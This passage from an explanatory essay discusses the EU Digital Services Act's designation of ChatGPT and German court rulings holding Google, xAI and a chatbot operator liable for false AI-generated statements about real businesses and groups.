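A specific warning, such as one telling a parent that every page about Ulvexa came from its seller, might work better than a general disclaimer because it is more like the labels that worked on social media. Nobody has tested such warnings on people who ask chatbots about real data voids.

### Duties for services with 45 million users

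The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already places additional requirements on search engines and online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission designates them as "very large". Google Search and Bing were the first two search engines designated, in April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*.

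The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer prompts by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, minors, elections and public security. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

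It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of its audience there. Many conversations involve no web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but says its consequences depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from a traditional search engine.

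The DSA requires large companies to look for risks and respond to them, taking both severity and probability into account. This requirement fits the argument that a company with more users should spend more on finding rare failures, but it doesn't make the company give each failure extra weight. The DSA also sets no maximum failure rate. Its rules on data access may be more useful. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. That data might include the missing figures on how often people ask questions that lead to data voids.

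### Liability for a single false answer

In German courts, by contrast, one false answer can be enough for liability. The best-known case is LG München I (2026), which a Munich regional court decided on May 28 and the press reported in June. Two publishing companies complained about AI Overviews shown for searches that combined the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overviews answered yes and linked the publishers to unrelated, dubious companies. None of the pages Google cited made that connection.

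The court held that an overview is Google's own statement, because the AI arranges the material in its own words and can add claims that appear in no source. Google argued that users could check the links. The judges replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. They also denied Google the DSA's protection for companies that merely host other people's content.

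The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It didn't decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained and a similar overview still appeared eight days later. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google plans to appeal.

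According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Google publicly responded that "the vast majority of answers" are accurate. This claim about the average was no defense here, because under the rule the court applied, a company can be responsible for a false statement without being at fault, however many other answers are correct.

The Munich case concerned search summaries, but other German courts have reached similar results for chatbots. In September 2025, a Hamburg court prohibited xAI from repeating a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about the campaign group Campact, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm held a medical practice's operator liable for false statements by the chatbot on its website. The court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots*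 (2026). That ruling concerns a business that used a chatbot, not the developer of the underlying model. It can still be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

The Munich and Hamburg orders protect the people and organizations that a false answer is about. A parent who believed a chatbot's reassurance about a fake supplement, or a woman who believed that Daejon Love played for the 49ers, would need a different legal claim, because those false answers damaged nobody's reputation.
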